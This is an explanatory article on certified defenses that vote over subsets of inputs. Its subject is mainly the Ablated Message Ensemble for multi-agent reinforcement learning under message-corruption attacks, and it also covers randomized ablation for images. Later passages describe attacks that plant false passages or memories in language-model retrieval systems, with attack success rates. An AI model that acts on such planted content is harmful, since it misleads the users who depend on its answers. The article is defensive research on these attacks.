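# Voting over subsets of messages as a certified defense for communicating agents

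## Corrupted messages between cooperating agents, and the idea of voting over subsets

The Ablated Message Ensemble (AME) protects an artificial agent that relies on messages from other agents when an attacker may have falsified some of them. The agent decides many times, each time using only a few of the messages it received, and then takes the most common action (or the median, where actions are numbers such as a speed). It does not try to work out which messages are false. If the attacker controls few enough senders, most of these partial decisions use no false messages, and a proof about the final action follows by a counting argument. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*. As far as they knew, it was the first certifiable defense against communication attacks in multi-agent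 reinforcement learning. The conference version appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR as *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Multi-Agent Communication* (2023).

### Teams that learn to communicate

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward over time. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing an action based on what it has observed so far. In the multi-agent version, several agents learn side by side in one environment. Each usually sees only part of it, which is the main reason to let them communicate. The standard formal model is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process. It consists of the agents, the states of the world, the actions open to each agent, a rule for what each agent observes, a rule for how the world changes, and a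 reward. *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a compact version that adds a set of possible messages for communication. A policy then chooses an action based on both the agent's own history and the messages the others have just sent.

In FoodCollector, one of the test environments that Sun and colleagues use, agents trained with messages earned far more reward than agents trained without them. Nine agents of different colors move around a flat arena, and each looks for food of its own color. Each agent has six short-range sensors, so it sees only what is nearby. An agent loses half a point at every step while it still has food to find. The agents' movements do not affect one another, and they can help each other only by sharing information. When the red agent comes across blue food, for example, it sends the blue agent its own position and the distance to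 the food.

In a second environment, InventoryManager, ten distributors stock three products, and each of 300 buyers places a request with a distributor picked at random. Each distributor therefore sees about 30 requests per step, a rather noisy sample of demand. If all ten share their figures, each can restock based on all 300 requests. Here too, communication raised the reward. The messages overlap heavily because each is a sample of the same underlying demand. AME depends on this kind of overlap. If several messages support the same decision, an agent can reach it by looking at only a few of them at a time.

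*Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) describes the common arrangement, in which agents learn together, sharing experience and even network parameters. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations, and messages supply some of the information it can't observe. Training typically happens in a simulator where nobody tampers with anything. The blue agent always finds food at the location given in a message, so it learns to go there, and training gives it no reason to discount messages.

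### What the attacker may do

After deployment that habit becomes a weakness. Sun, Zheng and colleagues give an example in *Certifiably Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Communication*, a short workshop version of the AME paper. A teammate reports "Bomb at (3,-1)", but an attacker changes one word and the receiving agent reads "Gold at (3,-1)". An attacker could do this by intercepting a wireless link. Encryption would prevent that, but it would not stop an attacker who has broken into the sender and alters the message before it leaves. In both cases the sender keeps behaving normally, which makes the source of the false message hard to spot.

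Recent measurements suggest that the damage can be large but varies a great deal. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) attacked undefended agents by altering messages to one agent at a time. In one simulated environment, up to 20 vehicles on a road network with four junctions share what they see to avoid each other. Without an attack, the vehicles had 0.14 collisions per episode on average. The worst attack, applied at roughly three quarters of the time steps, raised that to 22. Attacks had much less effect on vehicles that used a learned code with a handful of possible messages, raising their collisions from 0.16 to at most 0.67. All of these attacks assumed full knowledge of the system and kept the altered messages within a fixed distance of the originals.

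AME defends against a different attacker, which is much stronger in one respect. At each time step, the receiving agent gets n messages, one from every other agent. The attacker may replace up to C of them with anything at all, and may choose different senders each time. It may know the receiving agent's policy and coordinate the false messages so that they agree with one another. The receiving agent doesn't know which messages are corrupted, only that there are at most C of them, where C is less than n/2, so true messages outnumber false ones. The agent's own observations and the messages during training are not corrupted. The definition also covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor that reports nonsense, because an accident cannot be worse than the worst thing an attacker could have sent.

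The defense has to assume that fewer than half of the messages are false. If an agent receives four messages, two reading "bomb" and two reading "gold", and two of the four may be false, either pair could be true, and no rule that treats the senders alike can tell which. Sun and colleagues argue that the assumption is realistic because corrupting each additional sender takes effort, and because hardware faults usually affect a limited share of the channels. That seems fair when an attacker has to break into each sender separately, but it is less convincing for a fleet in which every vehicle runs the same software with the same security hole, because whoever gets into one can probably get into all of them.

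Most research on attacks against neural networks uses another definition, in which the attacker may change the whole input but only slightly. For messages, this means that each received message must lie within a small distance ε of the message sent. This definition was developed for images, where people cannot see a small change, and it fits messages less well. Swapping "bomb" for "gold", or sending a coordinate from the far side of the map, is a numerically large change, and a defense built for changes below ε does not protect against it. Standen and colleagues note that when only a fixed list of messages is valid, the receiver can replace each received message with the nearest valid one. This removes small changes, so the attacker has to replace whole messages.

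However, neither definition contains the other. AME's attacker can alter C messages in any way but cannot alter the remaining n − C. The definition therefore excludes a faint disturbance on all n channels at once, and the proofs about AME do not cover it.

### What a certificate is

Attacking a defense is the obvious way to test it, but a defense has to block every attack, including those nobody has tried yet. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe a pattern that has recurred over a decade of work on neural networks: researchers propose a defense and show that it works against known attacks, and then stronger or better-tuned attacks weaken it. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) trace one such chain in *Position*. Training on simple one-step attacks led to multi-step attacks, a defense called defensive distillation countered those, and attackers later got past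 that too.

Defenses for communicating agents had the same problem before AME. Xue and colleagues built a message filter in which a detector estimates how likely each message is to be malicious and a second network reconstructs the suspicious ones. They note that the filter's effectiveness can drop quickly once malicious agents know about it and adjust. An attack trained or designed against the particular defended agent is called an adaptive attack, and it is the kind that matters for security. To counter such attacks, they treated attack and defense as a game and trained the filter against a growing collection of attackers. This improved its performance in the worst cases they could produce, but it does not guarantee anything about attackers outside the collection. Their setup also assumes that malicious agents do not cooperate with one another.

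A certificate replaces this search for attacks with a proof that no attack within a stated definition can change the outcome by more than a stated tolerance. The proof is computed on the deployed system and does not depend on how the attacker chooses its false messages, so it covers methods nobody has thought of yet as well as random noise. Brau and colleagues note that a model may be very hard to fool even when there is no way to prove it. A missing certificate therefore does not show that an attack exists.

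A certificate for a classifier usually establishes that a prediction is stable, but a stable prediction can still be wrong. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same answer for every input, which is certified everywhere but useless. Similarly, an agent that stands still whatever messages it receives can't be misled by false ones, but it will never find food. Cullen and colleagues also warn that a certificate can't be used to tell whether an input has already been attacked.

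AME's basic guarantee has a somewhat different form, which partly answers that last complaint. It applies to the messages as they arrive, including false ones, and ties the chosen action to actions that the agent's policy would have picked from true messages alone. How good those actions are depends on how well the policy performs with only a few messages, which the certificate cannot improve.

### Five messages, one of them false

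Suppose an agent has five teammates, A to E, who each report a position along a road, and it wants to drive to roughly the average. The true reports are 9, 10, 10, 11 and 10, which average 10. If an attacker takes control of E and sends 1,000 instead, the average rises to 208, so a single false message sends the agent far from the right position.

Now let the agent look at two messages at a time. Five messages form ten pairs:

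- AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD contain only true messages. These are the clean subsets, six of them.
- AE, BE, CE and DE contain the false one. These are the tainted subsets, four of them.

The agent averages each pair separately. The six clean pairs give 9.5, 9.5, 10, 10, 10.5 and 10.5, and the four tainted pairs all give more than 500. The median of the ten results is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth, which are both 10.5, so the agent drives to 10.5 without needing to know that E was the liar. The attack has moved the result by 0.5, whereas it moved the plain average by 198. Sending a million instead of a thousand would not change the median, because the four tainted results are already the largest.

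The same count works for a choice between distinct actions, such as turning left or right, with a majority vote in place of the median. If every clean pair leads the policy to turn left, left gets six votes, and the attacker controls at most four votes for anything else. But if the clean pairs split three to three between left and straight on, four coordinated votes for turning right would win. The clean subsets must therefore outnumber the tainted ones and also agree with each other to some extent. The exact condition is part of the proof about a single action.

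The general counts follow from the same reasoning. Write k for the number of messages in a subset. There are (n choose k) ways to pick k messages out of n. A subset is clean if all k of its messages come from the n − C that the attacker did not touch, so:

- clean subsets: (n − C choose k)
- tainted subsets: (n choose k) − (n − C choose k)

In the toy case, n = 5, C = 1 and k = 2, so 6 subsets are clean and 4 contain the corrupted message. If the attacker corrupts fewer than C messages, there are more clean subsets, so it is safe to count as though the attacker corrupts exactly C.

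Most subsets can contain a false message even when most messages are true. If the attacker controls two of the five senders, which the bound C < n/2 allows, only three of the ten pairs of messages are clean. If each subset holds a single message, n − C of the n subsets are clean, which is a majority. Larger subsets give each partial decision more information but are more likely to include a false message.

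Randomized ablation already used a similar idea for images. A classifier labels many copies of a picture, each with most of its pixels hidden, and a vote over those labels decides the final one. Sun and colleagues adapted this idea to whole messages and to agents that must act repeatedly.

In the paper, N is the number of agents in the team, including the receiving agent, so the number of messages received, written n here, is N − 1. FoodCollector has nine agents, so n = 8. With k = 2 and C = 2, there are 28 subsets, 15 clean and 13 tainted, a much narrower margin than the toy case might suggest. When n is large, evaluating every subset takes a lot of computation, so the agent can evaluate D randomly chosen subsets instead.

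| Here | Meaning | In the AME paper |
|---|---|---|
| n | messages the receiving agent gets at each step | N − 1 |
| C | the most messages the attacker can corrupt at any step | C |
| k | messages in each subset | k, the ablation size |
| D | subsets the agent actually evaluates | D, the sample size |
| subset | a choice of k of the n messages | k-sample |
| base policy | the policy that acts on the agent's own history and one subset | message-ablation policy |
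| voting policy | the policy that runs the base policy on many subsets and takes the majority or median action | message-ensemble policy |

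## How ablation certifies an image classifier

AME's counting argument comes from image classification, where the attacker falsifies pixels instead of messages. The attacker may change at most r of an image's d pixels, but may set those to any value. Researchers call this a sparse attack, or an L0 attack, after the L0 distance, which counts the pixels at which two images differ. Levine and Feizi (2019) developed randomized ablation as a defense against it in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*.

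### Voting over mostly blank images

Randomized ablation uses a base classifier trained to label images from only k of their d pixels. To label a new image, the program picks k pixels at random, blanks the other d − k, and runs the base classifier on the result. It repeats this thousands of times, choosing new random pixels each time, and returns the most frequent label. Images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels each. With only 45 of them visible at a time (less than 6%), the vote labels 96.7% of the digits correctly.

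If hidden pixels were painted black, the base classifier could not tell them from pixels that really are black. Levine and Feizi therefore store each grey value s as the pair (s, 1 − s), so black becomes (0, 1) and white becomes (1, 0). A hidden pixel is (0, 0), which matches no shade because the two values for any shade add up to one. Color images use the same encoding, with six channels instead of three.

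The exact code for hidden pixels matters little as long as they can be distinguished from real ones. Using the average grey of the training set instead lowered MNIST accuracy by less than half a point. Random filler is much worse because it obscures which pixels are real. Lee and colleagues used it in a method from the same year, which could certify the label of the median MNIST image against changes to 4 pixels. Randomized ablation doubled that to 8.

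### How far an attacker can move the vote

Suppose the attacker changes r pixels, and consider one particular choice of k pixels to keep. If none of the changed pixels is among them, the ablated image is exactly the same as before the attack, so the base classifier returns the same label. The attacker can influence only those choices that include at least one changed pixel. The same count as for messages gives the share of choices within the attacker's reach:

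Δ = 1 − (d − r choose k) / (d choose k).

A label's vote share is the fraction of all choices for which the base classifier returns that label. Changing r pixels can raise or lower any label's share by at most Δ. In the worst case for a label, every choice that includes a changed pixel switches its vote from that label to another. The proof assumes only that the classifier gives identical outputs for identical inputs. In the example with five messages, Δ is the tainted share of the pairs, 4/10.

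Two certificates follow:

- If the top label has a share above 1/2 + Δ, it still has more than half the votes after any attack on r pixels, so it wins however the other votes fall.
- If the top label leads the runner-up by more than 2Δ, it also still wins, since the attacker can take at most Δ from the leader and give at most Δ to the runner-up.

These conditions are the same when there are only two labels, but the second can certify more when there are more labels. For example, if the top label has 80% of the votes and no other label has more than 3%, the first certificate works for any Δ below 0.30 and the second for any Δ below 0.385.

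On MNIST with k = 45 and an attack on r = 8 pixels, the share of choices that avoid all eight is 739/784 × 738/783 × … × 732/777, or about 0.622. This makes Δ about 0.378, so more than about 87.8% of the ablated images must be classified as the top label. At 12 changed pixels, Δ exceeds one half, so neither certificate can succeed at this k, even if the vote is unanimous.

Nobody can compute these shares exactly in practice, because there are about 4 × 10^73 ways to pick 45 pixels out of 784. Levine and Feizi instead estimate them from random samples. They use 1,000 ablated images to find the likely winner and 10,000 more to put a lower limit on its share, with 95% confidence. The certificate relies on that limit, so it has the same 5% chance of error. They chose the first certificate for their experiments. The second needs limits that hold for all the labels at once, and with many labels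 the added estimation error can outweigh the benefit of the weaker condition.

### Results, and why the certificate peaks at a middle k

On MNIST, the median certificate is 8 pixels at k = 45, meaning that at least half of the test images have a correct label that no change to 8 pixels can overturn (misclassified images count as failures). Levine and Feizi also tested the classifier with the Pointwise attack, an existing method that queries a classifier repeatedly. The attack needed to change 31 pixels in the median image, compared with 9 for an unprotected network and 22 for the best earlier defense. The true minimum for the median image is therefore probably between 8 and 31 pixels. The upper figure is less certain because the Pointwise attack wasn't designed for this defense, and a better attack might need fewer pixels. However, the test also counted abstentions as successes for the attack,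 which could have lowered the figure. The unprotected network classified 99.1% of digits correctly, about 2.4 points more than the defended classifier.

The defense loses more accuracy on harder images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten categories, the vote with k = 75 was right 78% of the time, against 93% for an unprotected network, and the median certificate was 7 pixels. The base classifier also memorized its training photographs. It labeled 99% of them correctly when ablated but only 74% of ablated test photographs, even though it would almost never have seen the same ablation twice. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, keeping k = 1,000 of each image's 50,176 pixels gave 61% accuracy, against 76% for an unprotected network of the same type, and a median certificate of 16 pixels.

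Levine and Feizi varied k on MNIST and found that the certificate grows and then shrinks as k increases. The table shows a few of their values, with the last column calculated from the formula for Δ.

| Pixels kept, k | Accuracy | Median certificate | Vote share needed to certify 8 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.3% | none | 55% |
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 pixels | 69% |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 pixels | 88% |
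| 60 | 97.8% | 7 pixels | 97% |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 pixels | more than 100% |

When k is small, the attacker reaches few of the ablated images and the threshold is low, but the base classifier sees so little of each image that its votes scatter. At k = 20 the winning label needs only 69% of the votes to be certified, but on the median image it gets fewer. As k grows, the votes agree more often, and at first this more than makes up for the rising threshold. Past about 45 pixels, most ablated images already get the right label, so extra pixels add few correct votes while Δ keeps rising. Accuracy without an attack rises throughout, so tuning k on clean images alone gives a value too large for the certificate.

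The ImageNet results show that the choice of k also depends on the measure used. Among images that received a certificate for the correct label, the median certificate was 33 pixels at k = 1,000 and about 63 at k = 500. But the classifier with 500 pixels was right only 53% of the time, and its median certificate over all images fell to zero.

### Patches, and certificates without sampling

A sticker on a road sign also changes a limited number of pixels, but they are all next to each other. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) exploits this by keeping a block of neighboring pixels instead of scattered ones. In an 8 by 8 pixel image with a 3 by 3 patch, four pixels picked independently include part of the patch 46% of the time, while a 2 by 2 block does so only 25% of the time.

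Vertical columns worked better still in their tests. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so a column 4 pixels wide has 32 possible positions (columns wrap around at the edge). A 5 by 5 patch always touches 8 of these columns, so the attacker controls at most 8 votes, and a lead of 17 votes always certifies the label. Certified accuracy, the share of images given a correct label that no such patch can change, was 57.6%, compared with 30.3% for the best earlier certified defense.

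With so few positions, the program can try all of them. It needs 32 runs of the base classifier instead of the 10,000 to 100,000 that randomized ablation uses, and the certificate is exact, with no confidence level. Removing the sampling error also let Levine and Feizi certify more images. They certified 57.4% of validation images when they counted every column once, against 50.4% when they used random columns and estimated the shares. This is encouraging for messages, where trying every subset is often feasible. Message defenses that split the senders into disjoint groups also need few runs.

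This approach requires a stronger assumption about the attacker. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) objects that certificates of this kind depend on the assumed size and placement of the patch. In medical images, for example, artifacts may be irregular, overlapping, or spread across several regions.

A related family of defenses hides a small part of the image and keeps the rest. PatchCleanser, a well-known example, slides masks over the image, alone and in pairs, and certifies the label if the classifier labels every masked version correctly. This again depends on how well the base classifier copes with missing pixels. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. With an ordinary classifier, it certified only 4.8% of the images, because a mask over the center hides the digits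 that distinguish speed limits of 30, 50 and 80. After they trained the classifier on images covered by the defense's own masks, the same procedure certified 60.0%. Accuracy on clean images, with the defense running, fell only from 96.1% to 93.7%. They trained each version once, so the exact figures may shift, but chance is unlikely to explain a 55-point gain.

### How much better the certificates can get

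Randomized ablation assumes the worst about every vote within the attacker's reach. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) showed in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* that a tighter analysis gains almost nothing for the single top label. Their formula improves on the original only by rounding, since a vote share must be a whole number of choices divided by the total, and the difference in their experiments was negligible. They also proved that no method can certify more pixels than their formula does from the vote shares alone, because for any larger attack, some base classifier with exactly those shares would lose the label or end in a tie.

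A statistical method that estimates the shares more accurately raised certified accuracy on ImageNet against changes to 5 pixels from 58.6% to 60.8%. A weaker guarantee, that the correct label stays among the top three, held for 69.2% of the images.

The impossibility proof holds only when nothing is known beyond the vote shares. Knowing each ablated image's vote allows a tighter count. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for patches. For each possible patch position, the program reassigns every vote the patch touches to the rival label and checks whether the winner still leads.

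Suppose eleven strips of an image vote panda, panda, cat, panda, panda, cat, panda, panda, cat, panda, panda, and a patch can touch any three neighboring strips. Panda leads 8 to 3. The 2Δ rule requires a lead of more than six votes, so it cannot certify this result. However, any three neighboring strips include one that already voted cat, so the attacker can take only two votes from panda. Panda still wins 6 to 5 in the worst case. One can run the same check over every set of C corrupted senders.

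Another option is to leave the classifier unchanged and prove directly that no sparse attack changes its output. This avoids the loss of accuracy that comes with ablation, but it is slow. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that a small MNIST image has about 2.4 × 10^12 possible sets of five pixels, so its verifier has to rule out large groups of sets at once. Against changes to five pixels, the verifier certified 87% of the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images for which no successful attack was known. It typically took one to three minutes per image, too long for an agent that acts several times a second. At six pixels, the share certified fell to 57%. The CIFAR-10 tests covered only three-pixel changes on ten images. The networks tested had at most about 35,000 neurons, whereas ablation works with any classifier, including large ones for ImageNet.

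Most of this research certifies a clean test image, proving that an attack would not change its label. A deployed system sees only the image it receives, which may already have been altered. A voting defense's guarantee still applies in this case because distance is symmetric. If the attack changed at most r pixels, the original lies within r pixels of the received image, so when the received image passes the threshold, the original must have had the same winning label.

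Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) proved in *MRCert* that masking defenses such as PatchCleanser lack this property. If a clean image is certified, no patched version that fools the undefended classifier can be certified. Their own masking method, MRCert, avoids this by using up to four masks at a time. On ImageNet, with patches 16 pixels wide, it guarantees both the right label and a certificate, before and after any attack, for 38.7% of the images, compared with 30.5% for a current voting defense.

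The same voting defense certifies 50.9% of the images when they are clean. About two fifths of those, then, are guaranteed to keep their label under attack but not to keep their certificate.

### From pixels to senders

The same method applies to an agent if senders take the place of pixels. The number of pixels d becomes the number of messages n, the r changed pixels become the C corrupted messages, and Δ becomes the tainted share of the subsets. Each message usually contains several numbers, and Sun and colleagues point out that corrupting C messages is an L0 attack on the policy's inputs, confined to the numbers in those messages. AME keeps or drops whole messages rather than individual numbers, which helps for the same reason that columns help against patches.

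Suppose an agent receives eight messages of ten numbers each, and two of the messages are false. If the agent kept 20 of the 80 numbers at random, it would avoid every false one about 0.1% of the time. If it keeps two whole messages at random, which also gives it 20 numbers, it avoids the false ones in 15 of 28 cases, or 54%. The base policy also always sees the agent's own observations, whereas the image classifier sees only its k pixels.

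Having so few messages makes computation much easier. An agent can run its policy on all 28 pairs, so it knows the vote exactly and the guarantee has no sampling error. But the attacker also controls a much larger share of the input. Two messages out of eight are 25%, while eight pixels out of 784 are 1% of an MNIST image. With pairs, Δ is then 13/28, and the image certificate would require all 28 votes to agree. AME's basic guarantee is therefore weaker, ensuring only that some clean subset supports the action.

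Actions, unlike class labels, can also be continuous. If one subset leads to a driving speed of 41 miles per hour and another to 42, counting identical answers treats these nearly equal speeds as a disagreement. Randomized ablation doesn't handle this case, and AME takes the median instead. Finally, a classifier labels an image once, while an agent decides again at every step. A 5% chance of error may be acceptable for a single image, but the risk accumulates over a long episode, so Sun and colleagues evaluate every subset when that is computationally feasible.

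## Choosing how many messages each subset holds

The designer has to fix the subset size k before training, because the base policy learns to act on exactly k messages. Larger subsets give the policy more information but are more likely to include a corrupted message. The designer can calculate the upper limit on k from n and C.

### The clean-majority condition

More than half of all subsets must be clean:

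(n − C choose k) > ½ (n choose k).

Sun and colleagues need this condition for their guarantee for continuous actions, where the agent takes the median. For discrete actions, the certificate also depends on how many votes each action receives.

The clean share is easiest to calculate by picking the messages one at a time. The first is true with probability (n − C)/n. If it is, the second is true with probability (n − C − 1)/(n − 1), and so on. The clean share is the product of these k factors. When k = 1, the share is (n − C)/n, which meets the condition of exceeding one half whenever C < n/2. Each further message multiplies the share by a number below one, so if the condition fails for some k, it fails for every larger k.

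In FoodCollector, n = 8. With C = 2, the clean share is 6/8 (75%) at k = 1, 15/28 (53.6%) at k = 2, and 20/56 (35.7%) at k = 3, so the largest allowed k is 2. InventoryManager has n = 9, which gives clean shares of 77.8%, 58.3% and 41.7% for the same values of k, so the limit is again 2. Sun and colleagues use k = 2 in both environments.

The table gives the largest k that meets the condition. A dash means that at least half of the messages are false, so no k works.

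| Messages received, n | C = 1 | C = 2 | C = 3 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | – | – | – | – |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | – | – |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 | – | – |
| 20 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 | – |
| 29 | 14 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 50 | 24 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 100 | 49 | 29 | 20 | 12 | 6 |

The same condition appears in defenses for language models that answer questions from retrieved documents, where an attacker may have planted some of the passages. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms subsets of the retrieved passages, represents each subset as a point in space, and looks for the smallest ball that contains more than half of the points, which works roughly like a median. The paper states the full condition, but its algorithm only requires a subset to hold fewer than half of the passages, which is the limit in the C = 1 column of the table. With 20 passages, the algorithm would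 allow k = 9, although two planted passages lower the limit to 5.

### A rule of thumb

Each time a true message is picked, the false ones make up a larger part of what is left. None of the k factors can therefore exceed the first one, and the clean share is at most (1 − C/n)^k. This means that the largest k depends mainly on the fraction of messages that are false:

- At 10% false, 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48, so k is at most 6.
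- At 20%, 0.8^3 is 0.51 and 0.8^4 is 0.41, so k is at most 3.
- Above about 29%, even two messages are too many, because 0.71 squared is about one half. Only k = 1 remains.

Small teams may not reach these limits. When 10% of messages are false, the largest k is 4 for ten messages, 5 for twenty and 6 for fifty, and it stays at 6 for larger teams. Adding teammates helps if the attacker can still corrupt only two or three of them, but it does little if the attacker can compromise a fixed share of the machines.

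The tainted share is never more than kC/n, so any k below n/(2C) is safe. The largest safe k therefore lies between n/(2C) and about 0.7n/C. For n = 29 and C = 3, these values are about 4.8 and 6.8, and the largest safe k is exactly 5.

### Narrow majorities

If the agent evaluates every subset, the guarantee about the median holds as long as more than half of the subsets are clean. A narrow majority is less reliable when the agent evaluates only a random sample, because the sample can easily contain more tainted subsets than clean ones.

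Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, measured this for a language model that answers questions about company policy from stored memories. The system answers each question five times, each time from five randomly chosen memories, and takes the majority verdict. Without the voting, planted memories produced the attacker's answer in 93% to 100% of cases.

| Memories | False ones | Clean share at k = 5 | Attack success |
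|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 75% | 8% |
| 11 | 1 | 55% | 38% |
| 12 | 2 | 32% | 80% |

The first two rows satisfy the clean-majority condition, yet the attack succeeded almost five times as often in the second as in the first. In the third row the condition fails, and the voting achieves little.

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025), which also samples documents for a language model, gives a formula for how many samples are enough. This number grows with the inverse square of the margin by which the clean share exceeds the required level. For n = 28 and C = 2, the largest allowed k is 8. At that k, the clean share is 50.3%, and by the formula about 330,000 random subsets are enough to be 99% sure of a clean majority. At k = 7, the share is 55.6% and about 750 subsets are enough. An agent that samples its subsets should probably use a k one below the largest allowed.

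### What small subsets cost

Sun and colleagues varied k, the number of messages in each subset, in FoodCollector and InventoryManager, with two corrupted messages in the attacked runs. As k grew, reward rose without an attack but fell under attack. They found k = 2 a good balance. At k = n, the only subset holds every message, so the agent follows the undefended policy.

Subsets of more than two messages don't meet the condition for C = 2, but agents using them still withstood the attacks better than undefended agents. The condition covers the worst possible attack, and a real attacker may be much weaker. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the largest k that meets the condition. A designer can choose a smaller k for more protection, or a larger one if ordinary performance matters more and a proof is not essential. As with the number of pixels kept in Levine and Feizi's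 defense, a larger k always does better in tests without an attacker, so those tests can't settle the choice.

Sharma's system gives some idea of how much voting over subsets reduces accuracy, though in a different setting. It answered 90% of ordinary questions correctly when it used all the retrieved memories and 85% when it voted over random subsets of five.

Performance without attacks can suffer much more when each sender knows something the others don't. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, compared AME with their own defense in three tasks with five agents each. Each agent therefore receives only four messages, and the condition allows no k above 1. In one task, Treasure Hunt, each agent knows where its own treasure is but can't collect it, so it has to tell the others. AME gave some protection against attacks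 but performed poorly without them. Yu and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on consensus, which keeps out information that only one sender has.

They were testing a rival method, but counting supports their explanation. Each message appears in k/n of the subsets. If the condition holds for even one false message, k is less than n/2, so every message is missing from most of the subsets. In FoodCollector with k = 2, a report from the only teammate that has seen the food appears in 7 of the 28 subsets, so the other 21 decisions are made without it. The report can still win a majority vote if those 21 votes are spread across enough different actions, but it can't easily move a median.

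More generally, under the clean-majority condition any C senders appear in fewer than half of the subsets, whether they are lying or are the only ones who know the truth. This limit comes from the defense itself, so better training of the base policy won't remove it. InventoryManager suffers less because its messages overlap heavily. In FoodCollector an agent keeps recent reports from its teammates, so several of them may point to the food by the time the agent needs them, which may be why k = 2 did well there.

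Subsets can be larger if the agent needs only one clean subset instead of a majority. *Among Us* (2023) describes such a method for robots that share what they perceive. The robot draws random groups of teammates until it finds one that reaches a consensus, and uses that group. With 10% attackers, five draws are enough to find four honest collaborators with 99% probability. With 20% attackers, twelve draws are enough to find five with the same probability, while the clean-majority condition would allow three at most. However, the robot must be able to recognize a clean group, which AME doesn't need to do.

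### When C is unknown

Designers often don't know how many senders an attacker could control. They can then fix k and find the largest C for which the condition still holds. The same table gives this C, because swapping k and C leaves the clean share unchanged. With 29 messages, k can be as large as 8 when two are false, so a policy with k = 2 tolerates eight false messages.

For eight messages, the guarantee covers up to three false ones with k = 1, two with k = 2, and one with k = 3. The designer can therefore choose k by deciding how much they would give up for more protection, which may be easier to judge than an attacker's resources. The guarantee is still conditional. If the agent uses k = 2 and three of the eight messages are false, it may still perform well, but the guarantee no longer applies.

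Sun and colleagues also suggest training several base policies with different values of k and switching between them during use. The agent could move to a smaller k when it needs more protection, or to a larger k when the votes are too scattered to certify an action, since decisions based on more messages tend to agree more. However, an attacker who can scatter the votes on purpose can push the agent toward a larger k, where false messages reach more of the subsets. The agent would have to check the certificate again for the new k.

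### Removing suspicious senders first

If the agent could identify some of the false messages and discard them, fewer would remain and k could be larger. Sun and colleagues propose a way to do this with a base policy trained at k = 1:

1. Feed the policy each sender's message on its own and note the action it suggests.
2. Take the median of all the suggested actions.
3. Score each sender by how far its action lies from that median, adding up the differences over all components of the action.
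4. Discard the messages of the senders with the highest scores, and vote over subsets of the rest.

In a test on a team with two compromised senders out of eight, the compromised senders had clearly higher average scores over twenty episodes than the six honest ones.

With n = 29 and C = 3, the largest k is 5. If the agent correctly removes one false message, 28 remain, two of them false, and the largest k rises to 8, though the agent needs a policy already trained for that size. As calculated above, k = 8 barely passes, so 7 is the more practical choice if the agent samples its subsets.

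If the agent removes an honest sender by mistake, however, the remaining 28 messages still include three false ones, and only 35% of the subsets are clean at k = 8. The guarantee no longer holds, and the agent cannot tell. Small teams can end up worse off than if they had removed nobody. With eight messages, two of them false, k = 2 meets the condition. After a wrong removal, two of the seven remaining messages are false, and the clean share at k = 2 falls to 10/21, or 47.6%, so even the original subset size no longer meets the condition.

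These mistakes are likely when communication is most valuable. The one teammate that has found the food suggests a different direction from everyone else, so it gets a high score. Yu and colleagues object to removing messages for a similar reason. A useful message contains something the receiver doesn't know, so the receiver can't reliably judge whether to trust it, and there is no obvious cutoff score. Their method reduces the weight of suspicious messages instead of discarding them. It did best overall in their tests, but it has no certificate, and they acknowledge that it also struggles when messages carry unique information.

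An attacker who knows about the scoring can also adapt to it. The attacker might behave well while the agent collects scores, or send messages that look harmless individually but mislead a policy that reads eight together. Sharma argues that filters that judge stored memories by content alone can never provide a worst-case guarantee, because an adaptive attacker can write a false entry that passes.

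Sun and colleagues do not claim a guarantee for the detection step either. A cautious agent could discard the suspicious message and still assume that all C false ones remain. With three false messages, the largest allowed k is 5 for both 29 and 28 messages, so discarding one would not change k. The larger k is justified only if someone has confirmed by other means, such as inspecting the machine, that the removed sender was compromised.

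## Training the policy on subsets and taking the vote

With k fixed, the designer trains the base policy in a clean environment, and the agent votes with it after deployment.

### Training on one random subset per step

At each training step, every agent follows the same procedure:

1. It receives its n messages and adds its latest observation to its history.
2. It picks k of the messages at random, with every subset equally likely.
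3. The base policy chooses an action from the history and those k messages, and the agent takes that action.
4. The learning algorithm updates the policy based on the reward, as in ordinary training.

During training, the policy runs once per step, just as it would without the defense. Sun and colleagues point out that each run also has a smaller input. A FoodCollector message contains eight numbers, so with k = 2 the policy receives 16 numbers from its teammates instead of 64. Training in FoodCollector lasted two million steps, enough for each of the 28 pairs of messages to come up about 70,000 times.

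Any learning algorithm can be used to train the policy. Sun and colleagues mainly used PPO (proximal policy optimization), which gradually shifts probability toward actions that turned out well, and had all agents share one network. They also tested QMIX, which learns a value for every action and picks the action with the highest value. In FoodCollector with discrete actions, agents trained with QMIX and AME withstood attacks much better than agents trained with QMIX alone.

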